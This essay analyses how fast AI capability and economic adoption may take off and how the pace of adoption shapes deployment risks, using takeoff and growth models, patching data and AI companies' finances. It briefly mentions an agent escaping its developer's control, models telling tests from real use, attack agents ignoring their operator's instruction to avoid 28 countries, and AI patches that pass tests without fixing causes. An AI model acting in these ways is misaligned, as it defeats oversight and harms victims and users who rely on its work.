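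In one of Davidson's examples, the gap is a factor of a million. Spending grows by 30% a year, and chips and algorithms each improve by 40% a year (all continuously compounded). These rates add up to 110%, so crossing the gap takes about 12.6 years. If spending stopped growing, it would take about 17 years. If training budgets grew as fast as the nine large cloud companies' capital expenditure has this year, it would take about nine years.

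In the full model, growth rates rise as AI improves, because AI that can do more valuable work attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. This feedback helps explain why Davidson's central forecast for takeoff was only about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

The model has almost no lag between AI being able to do a task and actually doing it. A task counts as one AI can do only if a willing organisation could adapt to using AI for it within a year. AI then takes over the task once there is enough computing capacity to replace the people who do it. Davidson warned that the model's GDP figures leave out possible delays, and he trusted its capability figures more. His guess that actual use would take about ten years to spread allows for some of those delays.

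Davidson did not expect regulation or integration work to cause long delays in AI research or chipmaking, the industries that most affect further AI progress. In his model, slow adoption by hospitals would therefore do little to slow capability gains. AI research has turned out roughly as he expected, since the laboratories quickly reorganised around their own models. His expectation is more doubtful for chipmaking. *GATE* cites an estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and better software can't remove most of that time.

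Even without the extra delays, Davidson's economic forecast differed greatly from the past. He expected the doubling time of world output to shrink by a factor of three or four, perhaps twice in a row. In the historical data he used, none of the five doublings since 1913 took less than half as long as the one before.

### A planner who never needs a loan

In *GATE*, investment buys computing capacity, computing capacity automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes adjustment costs, because chip factories and their suppliers can't grow overnight. The equation is

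I_Q = Q/(χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × I_q × H/Q)^χ - 1)

I_Q is the actual cost of new computing hardware, and I_q is what it would cost at ordinary prices. Q is the existing stock of compute, and H is how much compute a dollar buys at ordinary prices. The number a determines how soon the extra costs begin to matter, and χ determines how steeply they rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2.

Suppose a is 1 and χ is 3 (invented values). If the stock of compute grows by 50% in a year, the new compute costs 1.6 times the ordinary price. It costs 2.3 times as much if the stock doubles, and seven times as much if the stock quadruples.

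Higher adjustment costs slow the expansion but don't stop it. If the adjustment-cost parameter *a* doubles, the same spending adds only 73% to the stock instead of 100%. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so net growth falls from 70% to 43%. A patient buyer would also spread purchases over more years.

A similar equation, with χ equal to 2, covers other capital such as machines and buildings. Neither equation covers retraining staff or redesigning jobs.

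The buyer in the model is an imaginary planner who controls the whole world economy and tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner's only budget limit is that consumption and investment together can't exceed output, so the planner doesn't have to persuade a lender, pledge collateral or earn enough revenue by a certain date. If spending a quarter of world output on AI is worthwhile, the planner does it. Epoch AI chose this design partly to avoid guessing how AI markets will work, and acknowledges that it leaves out prices, interest rates and competition between companies.

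Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, under the model's default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027. They call that growth forecast extremely unlikely. Epoch AI describes the outputs as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own predictions.

Potlogea and Ho then made the planner more cautious. In one version, the planner sees only a tenth of the benefit of research spending and thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. Initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. Undervaluing research makes hardly any difference by itself, so most of the fall comes from the uncertainty. If workers also can't move to new tasks when AI replaces them, growth still reaches 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of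 tasks.

These growth rates are high partly because the model allows AI to add a very large number of workers. Its default settings imply an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest, but not severely. If AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and people moved to the other 70%, the economy's effective labour would rise to about 2.5 times its old level, or to 1.7 times if people couldn't move. With the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software development, the figures would be only 1.6 and 1.1.

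The speed of adoption then determines how quickly this gain arrives. If a 1% increase in effective labour raises output by 0.6%, the rise in effective labour to 2.5 times its original level would increase output by about 72%. That is growth of 20% a year if the gain is spread over three years, but less than 4% a year if it is spread over fifteen.

Actual investment is far below what even the model's cautious planner would spend. The nine cloud companies are spending $957 billion this year, less than 1% of world output. Potlogea and Ho treat the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they say the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They acknowledge the criticism that the model doesn't explicitly include diffusion. Real builders get their money back only when adopters pay, and many adopters have barely begun. Slow adoption and limited credit,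 which the model leaves out, are therefore good candidates for explaining much of the difference.

Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), mentions that the model also assumes AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment, which makes its forecasts too fast. The model also leaves out AI's effect on technology outside computing, which makes them too slow. Epoch AI still promotes the basic result. Its *Epoch impact report 2025*, which includes figures from January 2026, describes a world that puts over a fifth of its output into AI.

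### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. Someone has to invent a method and turn it into a product, then people have to start using it, and then organisations, laws and habits have to change around it. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages.

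Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex systems can fail in ways their developers miss. For example, Epic made a hospital tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of little use.

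Learning from experience is slower when experience is risky. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because they could put only a few more cars on the road each time the technology improved. In offices, much of what employees know isn't written down, so each organisation may have to do some of this learning separately.

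The evidence on depth of use supports them so far. They cited estimates that American workers used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of their work hours in August 2024. Two years later the figure was 5.3%, which is higher but still small, even though the models had improved greatly.

The historical evidence for a delay of decades is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on Paul David's account of factory electrification, but part of that forty-year delay was spent waiting for power lines, and most firms adopting AI don't have to wait for anything equivalent.

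In September 2025, in a guide on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they added that making a product available is different from people using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to one automatically. The example also counts against a fixed limit on the speed of adoption, because OpenAI removed an obstacle for all users at once by changing the product. But a bank's procedure for approving loans is much harder to replace than the habit of choosing a model from a menu.

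A common criticism of their argument is that a slow start is weak evidence about what comes later. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't show AI is like past technologies. Technologies that follow an S-curve also start slowly before speeding up.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not shortened their forecast in 2026. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they describe much office work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI mostly speeds up the middle layer, and they argue that better AI alone will not overcome the limits on the other two. The programmers in Demirer and colleagues' study, whose releases rose far less than their code, fit this description well. The firm that doubled its completed code changes fits it less well,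 because those changes had passed review.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another 2026 essay, still forecasts slow effects on employment but points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI.

They say their forecast is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. Even then, they expect limits outside the technology to hold back its effects. Better algorithms would not shorten a drug trial or make a regulator easier to persuade. The rapid growth of AI's share of research inside laboratories is therefore a reason to take the possibility that they are wrong more seriously, but it doesn't refute a forecast about hospitals and insurers.

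### Could AI get around slow organisations?

If AI becomes capable enough, firms may be able to deploy it much as they hire remote staff. A new remote employee doesn't need custom software. The firm gives her an account and some documents, and she asks colleagues about the rest. AI that could start work this way would avoid many of the costs of connecting a model to old systems. Davidson already measures AI's output by the number of remote workers needed to produce the same value.

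The weekend drop in business use suggests that firms aren't using AI this way on a large scale yet. OpenAI's research agents are highly reliable only on short tasks, so a manager would have to check their work constantly. More reliable agents would need less checking, so this evidence could become outdated quickly. But even a firm that could hire a thousand good remote workers tomorrow would still have to decide what they should do and be responsible for their mistakes.

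New firms can also avoid the delays of slow organisations, because they can design their work around AI from the start. Consistent with this, firms founded since ChatGPT's release use AI more heavily than older firms, and young American manufacturers got better results than older ones from earlier kinds of AI. Ferrando and colleagues also found that firms of any age that make significant use of AI expect faster sales growth and more investment than firms that don't use it.

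However, new firms take time to displace old ones. Suppose AI-based firms have 2% of an industry's sales, and their sales grow 20 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's (continuously compounded). They would reach half the market in about 19 years, or in about eight if they grew 50 points faster. Established firms can also adopt AI themselves, which would spread AI sooner but leave less room for the newcomers.

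The European survey shows little sign that displacement has begun. Firms that use AI are no more productive on average than those that don't, although users in information technology and research do report gains. Significant users also expect to raise their prices by 0.85 percentage points more than non-users over the next year. Higher prices could reflect better products, but they don't suggest that many cheap AI-based competitors have entered the market, since a newcomer with much lower costs would normally try to undercut its rivals. In banking and medicine, new firms also need licences, and customers may take years to trust them.

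AI can also build some of its own complements, such as the software that connects it to a firm's records. How much this shortens the delay depends on how much of the delay comes from work AI can do. If a firm needs four years for software work and then six for reorganisation, adoption would still take six years even if agents did all the software work instantly. AI laboratories reorganised quickly, but their work suits AI unusually well. Most other firms that used AI last winter hadn't begun to reorganise, so there was little reorganisation for AI to speed up.

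### Would expected growth make capital too expensive?

Fast growth could slow itself down by raising interest rates, which makes it more expensive to borrow for investment. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Expecting a catastrophe would have the same effect, because people see less point in saving for a future they may not have.

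The standard formula for the first effect is

r = β + η × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. β measures people's impatience, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. The planner in *GATE* has preferences of the same form, although the model has no market in which anyone pays interest. If β is 1% and η is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. Expected growth of 12%, as in Potlogea and Ho's cautious case, gives 13%.

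If a ten-point rise took the firm's cost of funds from 8% to 18%, the value of its $1 million integration project would fall from $284,000 to about -$111,000. This assumes the project still saves $300,000 a year. In a booming economy it might save more each year, as wages rose or the firm had more orders to process. If the savings grew by 9.3% a year, the project would be worth as much at 18% as it was at 8%.

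Higher rates would therefore mostly stop projects whose own returns don't keep up with the boom. If rates rose from 8% to 18%, a server that lasts five years would have to earn 28% more each year, while a building or power line that lasts forty years would have to earn more than twice as much. This would slow construction and electricity supply much more than chip purchases, unless those purchases depend on new power lines. Economic takeoff would then tend to be slower relative to capability takeoff.

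High interest rates are unlikely to stop rapid growth altogether. If they stopped so much investment that people no longer expected a boom, rates would fall again and some projects would resume. The more serious risk is that investors expect fast growth, and so push up rates, years before ordinary firms see any benefit. Those firms would then have to pay for integration while borrowing was expensive and their sales had barely changed.

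Chow and his colleagues also argue that low long-term real rates are evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. But these rates depend on the expected growth of consumption. Investors could accept fairly low rates even if they expected AI to match people at every task by 2030, provided they expected firms to take another twenty years to use it. High rates are also hard to interpret at present, because builders are borrowing so much. Even the yield on Microsoft's bonds reflects expected inflation and some risk of default, so inflation-protected government bonds are a better test.

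### One capability path, two economic takeoffs

A simple example separates improvements in AI from its use:

share of work that AI does = share of tasks AI can do × share of firms using AI × depth of use

Depth here means the share of the tasks AI can do that a firm using AI has handed over to it. This example assumes that AI can do 20% of tasks in year 0 and all of them from year 3, as in Davidson's central forecast. It also assumes that the share of firms using AI starts at 40% and follows a logistic curve with a k of 0.5, which is the speed in the Census data if every firm eventually adopts.

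At first, each firm that uses AI has handed it a quarter of the tasks AI can do, or 5% of the firm's work. In the slow case, AI's share of an adopter's work grows with a k of 0.3, so it would take about 15 years to rise from 10% to 90%. In the fast case, the share grows five times as quickly, perhaps because firms can hire AI like remote staff.

| Year | Tasks AI can do | Firms using AI | Depth, slow case | Work done by AI, slow case | Depth, fast case | Work done by AI, fast case |
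|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 25% | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 83% | 62% |
| 5 | 100% | 89% | 19% | 17% | 99% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 99% | 51% | 51% | 100% | 99% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

In both cases, capability takes off in three years. In the slow case, depth falls at first because AI's abilities grow faster than firms can hand over work.

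The effect on output also depends on how much each firm gains. Suppose AI halves the cost of the work it does and labour makes up 60% of all costs. Each further 10% of work that AI takes over then raises output by about 3%. In the slow case, AI adds 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over the first three years and about two points a year between years 5 and 10. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year, its growth barely reaches 5%, where Davidson's measure of economic takeoff begins. In the fast case, AI adds more than five points a year right away.

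Recent evidence is closer to the slow case for most firms, because users each report saving about as much time as in late 2024. The AI laboratories, and perhaps the few firms that spend thousands of dollars per employee each month, look more like the fast case. An average across the economy could therefore stay low while a few companies change very quickly.

Growth could still be fast even if adoption is slow. If AI could supply unlimited labour for every task that firms handed over, as in the earlier calculation with Epoch AI's default settings, the slow case would add about 4% a year to output in the first three years and 17% a year between years 5 and 10. The boom would come several years after the capability that made it possible, but growth would still be far faster than at any time in the history of the world economy.

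## How the pace of adoption changes the risks of deployment

In the slow case of the last example, AI can do every task from year 3, but it does less than 9% of the work. Few organisations would depend on AI yet, so some dangers would stay small. Others would be just as serious as in the fast case, because a skilled attacker or a careless laboratory needs only one capable model to cause serious harm.

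The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of AI by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Risks in the same category can depend on adoption in different ways. A hospital program that misses a disease and an AI agent that escapes its developer's control are both malfunctions, but the hospital program does more harm as more hospitals use it, while the agent could escape before its developer has any customers.

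| Risk | What it needs | Does low adoption limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Employers that hand over a lot of their work | Yes |
| Failures in critical services | Hospitals, banks or power companies that let AI act with little checking | Yes |
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Many organisations that rely on the same model and can't easily switch | Yes |
| Misuse by a few people | Access to one capable model | No |
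| Accidents inside AI laboratories | A capable model that the laboratory uses itself | No |

The risks that depend on adoption are affected more by how deeply organizations use AI and how much authority they give it than by how many people use it. A million employees using a chatbot to tidy their emails endanger critical services less than one electricity company that lets an AI agent switch its power lines on and off.

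Relying on one supplier is dangerous even if its product fails no more often than others. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to schedule operations, and each system fails on 1% of days. If the systems fail independently, about ten hospitals have trouble on a typical day, and their neighbours can help. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average number of failures is the same, but all 1,000 hospitals have trouble on the same days and none can help its neighbours.

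### Does slow adoption buy time?

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to spread, which is reassuring mainly because it would give institutions time to adapt. Suppose a regulator starts work on a rule for AI in lending when AI makes 5% of loan decisions, and needs three years to finish. At the speeds in the last section's example, AI would by then make about 11% of the decisions in the slow case and 83% in the fast case. A bank can change a system that handles a tenth of its loans much more easily than one that handles most of them.

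Gradual adoption exposes failures that tests miss. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now more often tell tests from real use, so developers could overlook dangerous abilities before release. If fifty hospitals adopt a tool a year before the rest, the others can learn from their mistakes.

When adoption is slow, insurers gain less experience with AI each year. Suppose a tool causes one insurance claim in every 10,000 uses. If customers use it 1,000 times a year, an insurer can expect one claim a decade, far too few to set a premium. With 100,000 uses a year, it can expect ten claims annually. The supplier may also replace the model every few months, so the insurer's records could describe a version that customers no longer use.

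Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, people may suffer serious harm. When a risk depends on how widely AI is adopted, slow adoption makes waiting less dangerous, but only if governments and firms use the time. It doesn't make waiting safer when the risk is misuse or a laboratory accident.

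### Sudden catch-up

Capability that firms leave unused can build up and then spread quickly. Suppose that, of 100 firms, ten would pay $1 million to integrate AI, 60 would pay at most $650,000 and 30 at most $300,000. No more firms adopt AI when the cost falls from $1 million to $700,000, but 60 more adopt it at once when the cost reaches $600,000.

Coding agents could lower the cost of adopting AI by taking over more of the integration work, and a surplus of computing capacity could make heavy use cheaper. Firms also copy each other. If adoption sped up for these reasons, a regulator who had watched ten firms use AI safely for years would have little time to prepare for another 60, which might have older systems or less experienced staff.

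A very sudden change has only limited historical precedent. American factories took about two decades to raise electric motors' share of their power from a quarter to more than three quarters. An abrupt change is most plausible where a supplier adds AI to a product that thousands of firms already use. Similarly, OpenAI greatly increased the use of reasoning models by making ChatGPT choose them automatically. With such a change, firms could give an agent access to their records long before they had worked out how to supervise it.

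### A queue for retraining

A late rush would be especially hard on workers, because a country can retrain and re-employ only so many people at once. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this limit as a queue. In the model, 35% of labour tasks eventually pass to AI whatever the speed of adoption, and a tenth of that change has happened at the start. Adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years in the slow case (speed parameter k = 0.3) and 4.4 years in the fast case (k = 1).

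Both cases displace the same number of people in the end, about 31.5% of the workforce. But at its peak, displacement reaches 2.6% of the workforce a year in the slow case and 8.75% in the fast one. The number of people who find their way back to work each year is

completions = Z × (1 - e^(-1.26 × U/Z))

U is the number of people in the queue, and Z is the most people the system can process in a year. The 1.26 comes from American training records and means that a person takes about nine and a half months on average to get through when there is no congestion. In the main scenario, Z is 2.6% of the workforce, equal to peak displacement in the slow case. A person could then expect to spend about a year in the queue if it held 1% of the workforce, and nearly four years if it held 10%.

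In the model, displaced workers can also leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability insurance, if that is worth more to them than staying in the queue. Staying is less attractive when the queue is longer or when wages after retraining are lower, and those wages fall when many retrained people look for work at the same time. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force and stay out rises from 8% in the slow case to 26% in the fast one, or from about 2.5% to about 8% of the whole workforce.

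These are model results, not observed effects of AI. Levy Yeyati set up the model so that the slow case would give 8%, in line with a January 2024 American survey of displaced workers. The results are sensitive to the assumed capacity of the retraining system. With half that capacity, the shares are 24% and 45%. In the model, automating work directly displaces workers, whereas a real employer might hire fewer people or give its staff other tasks.

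An employer that cuts jobs when the queue of displaced workers is long makes everyone else in it wait longer. Levy Yeyati estimates this cost to others at 1.29 years of average earnings for each extra person displaced at the peak of the slow case, falling to 0.46 five years later. Because the employer doesn't pay this cost, it may automate sooner than is best for society.

Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner, which could outweigh the harm. In the main scenario, the fast case is better overall if AI's remaining gain in labour productivity is more than 7.2%, assuming that the time people gain when they stop working has some value. If only market output counts, the gain has to exceed 12%. The paper compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of the gain: 1.4%, based on hours that workers reported, and 4.1% and 9.4%, based on work by the OECD. Only the highest estimate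 is above 7.2%, and none is above 12%.

The Census data imply a k of about 0.5, between the two cases, but they include firms that barely use AI. Few executives report that AI has changed their firm's employment, so there is little sign of such a queue yet.

### Attackers and defenders

Slow adoption can make misuse worse if it delays defenders more than attackers. Attackers can try a new model the day it comes out and ignore most of its failures, while defenders have to fix software without breaking it and then get every user to install the fix.

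On 31 August 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices, as Ezra and Zhang (2026) recount in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*. The agents wrote attacks on two flaws made public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim's system in less than four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and no supplier can switch off. The attacker didn't fully control them either, since they ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

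Attackers may not have to wait for a flaw to become public. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it involved, before a public fix existed.

Organisations usually respond much more slowly. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and 107 days for other flaws. If the chance of installing a fix were the same every day, a median of 87 days would mean that only 3% of organisations had installed it within four days. Cutting the median to 30 days would raise that share to 9%, and cutting it to a week would raise it to 33%. The true share is probably higher than 3%, since some organisations install urgent fixes immediately.

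Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest models. Moody's, which rates companies' debt, cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber capability. If it takes 87 days to patch half of the vulnerable installations, defenders have about one to four months of that head start to find a flaw, check it and write a fix. The other half would still be vulnerable when attackers caught up.

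### What happened to the flaws that AI found

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is a partial test of whether defenders can use such a head start. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) summarises a review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security company VulnCheck. On 2 November the ledger listed 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and another 217 marked as fixed, or about 4% of the combined total.

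Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 fixes include every fix maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the ledger lists only 217 of the flaws as "fixed". The higher figure is probably a better measure of repairs, but a fix protects users only after they install it.

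Both percentages make maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports are new. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in early November, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

Some of the reports also describe flaws that don't exist. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives. Maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. They rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity.

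Anthropic acknowledges that human checking is the main bottleneck. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller AI search, checks each finding before reporting it and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Checking is a complementary investment, like those firms need to make when they use AI at work, and the maintainers have to do it if the finder doesn't.

AI can't yet be relied on to write security fixes alone. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models try to repair six complex flaws, and few of the attempts fully succeeded. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. These were hard cases, and both developers have since released newer models.

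Companies with large security budgets seem to have done better. In an earlier update, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic chose these examples, but the public ledger leaves out fixes that companies make to their own software, so it gives too bleak a picture of defenders as a whole. The slowest repairs are likely to be in projects that can't pay for more staff.

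The figures show that AI can find flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them. This isn't evidence that attackers have benefited much, because a backlog of flaws measures exposure rather than harm. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, though the true number could be higher because some attacks go unnoticed.

### Debt, booms and safety decisions

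A developer's finances could also affect how carefully it tests its models. The best evidence comes from other industries. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more serious product recalls. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose with debt and unexpected cash losses, and fell when firms received more cash. A manager short of money can cut safety training this year and hope that no accident follows.

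Plenty of money doesn't necessarily make a firm careful, though. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines increased when metal prices rose, but injuries fell when mines gained cash without a stronger reason to produce more. High prices give a mine more money for safety, but they also make every hour of lost production more expensive.

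AI companies in a boom may face similar pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If a new model would raise its revenue by 10%, each extra month of testing would cost about $560 million in sales.

Anthropic has also committed to around $800 billion of computing, about six times its cash, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Competition and future bills therefore seem more likely to put pressure on Anthropic than an immediate shortage of cash. This could be different for a smaller company with debts to refinance. But neither the filing nor the studies of older industries show that financial pressure has made any AI company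 release a model too early.

A collapse in investment could make AI deployment safer or less safe. Kini and colleagues found that firms with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis had more recalls, which suggests that AI companies in trouble might cut safety staff. But with weaker demand, companies would lose less revenue by delaying a release, and in the mines the pressure to produce mattered more than the lack of cash. A collapse could also leave fewer AI companies, because those with cash could buy the others. The remaining companies might race less, but customers would have fewer alternatives when a model failed. This is a reasonable prediction, but no one has observed it in AI.

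Lenders have some reason to demand care, but much less than the public has. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, including $6 billion it owes to lenders, and it runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the public $100 billion. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion. But the owners can lose at most $4 billion and the lenders at most $6 billion, so their expected losses are only $40 million and $60 million. Together they have a financial reason to spend at most $100 million on prevention.

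Lenders may care more about quick repayment than about safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control, because creditors pressed them to cut costs. Moody's regards organisations that are slow to fix software flaws as the greatest credit risks, which could lead lenders to ask about security, but this doesn't show that borrowers have become more careful.

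Insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay for accidents, up to the limit of the policy. They could charge less to a bank that tests its lending model properly. But the evidence on debt and workplace safety doesn't cover insurers, and they lack the long record of claims they would need to learn which precautions work.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors. Such a filing is meant to tell investors how they could lose money, so it is a poor substitute for a public account of the dangers.

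### What a forecaster should track

| Risk | Figures to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Share of work hours that AI takes over; time displaced workers spend without a job | More of them leave the labour force |
| Failures in critical services | Decisions that AI makes without human review; serious incidents | AI gets more authority before operators have fixed known failures |
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Share of hospitals, banks and utilities that use the same model; time needed to switch | Staff can no longer do the work without it |
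| Misuse by a few people | Lag between open-weight and leading models; time from disclosure to attack and to installed fix | Attacks speed up while repairs don't |
| Accidents inside laboratories | Share of research that AI leads; what agents may do unsupervised; internal incidents | Agents' access grows faster than the checks on them |
| Sudden catch-up | Cost of integration; share of firms that have redesigned their work | A widely used product adds agents that can act on customers' records |
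| Financial pressure on safety | Debt and purchase commitments relative to cash; time spent testing each model | Testing gets shorter as bills or competition increase |

The share of firms that use AI isn't in the table because it mixes light and heavy use.

Figures on misuse go out of date fastest. The data behind the 87-day median were collected in February, before the print-server attack and the start of Project Glasswing, and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Employment data change more slowly, but a forecaster who waits for the participation rate to fall will see the problem late, because workers who lose their jobs may search for months before giving up. The time displaced workers take to find a job should show the problem earlier.
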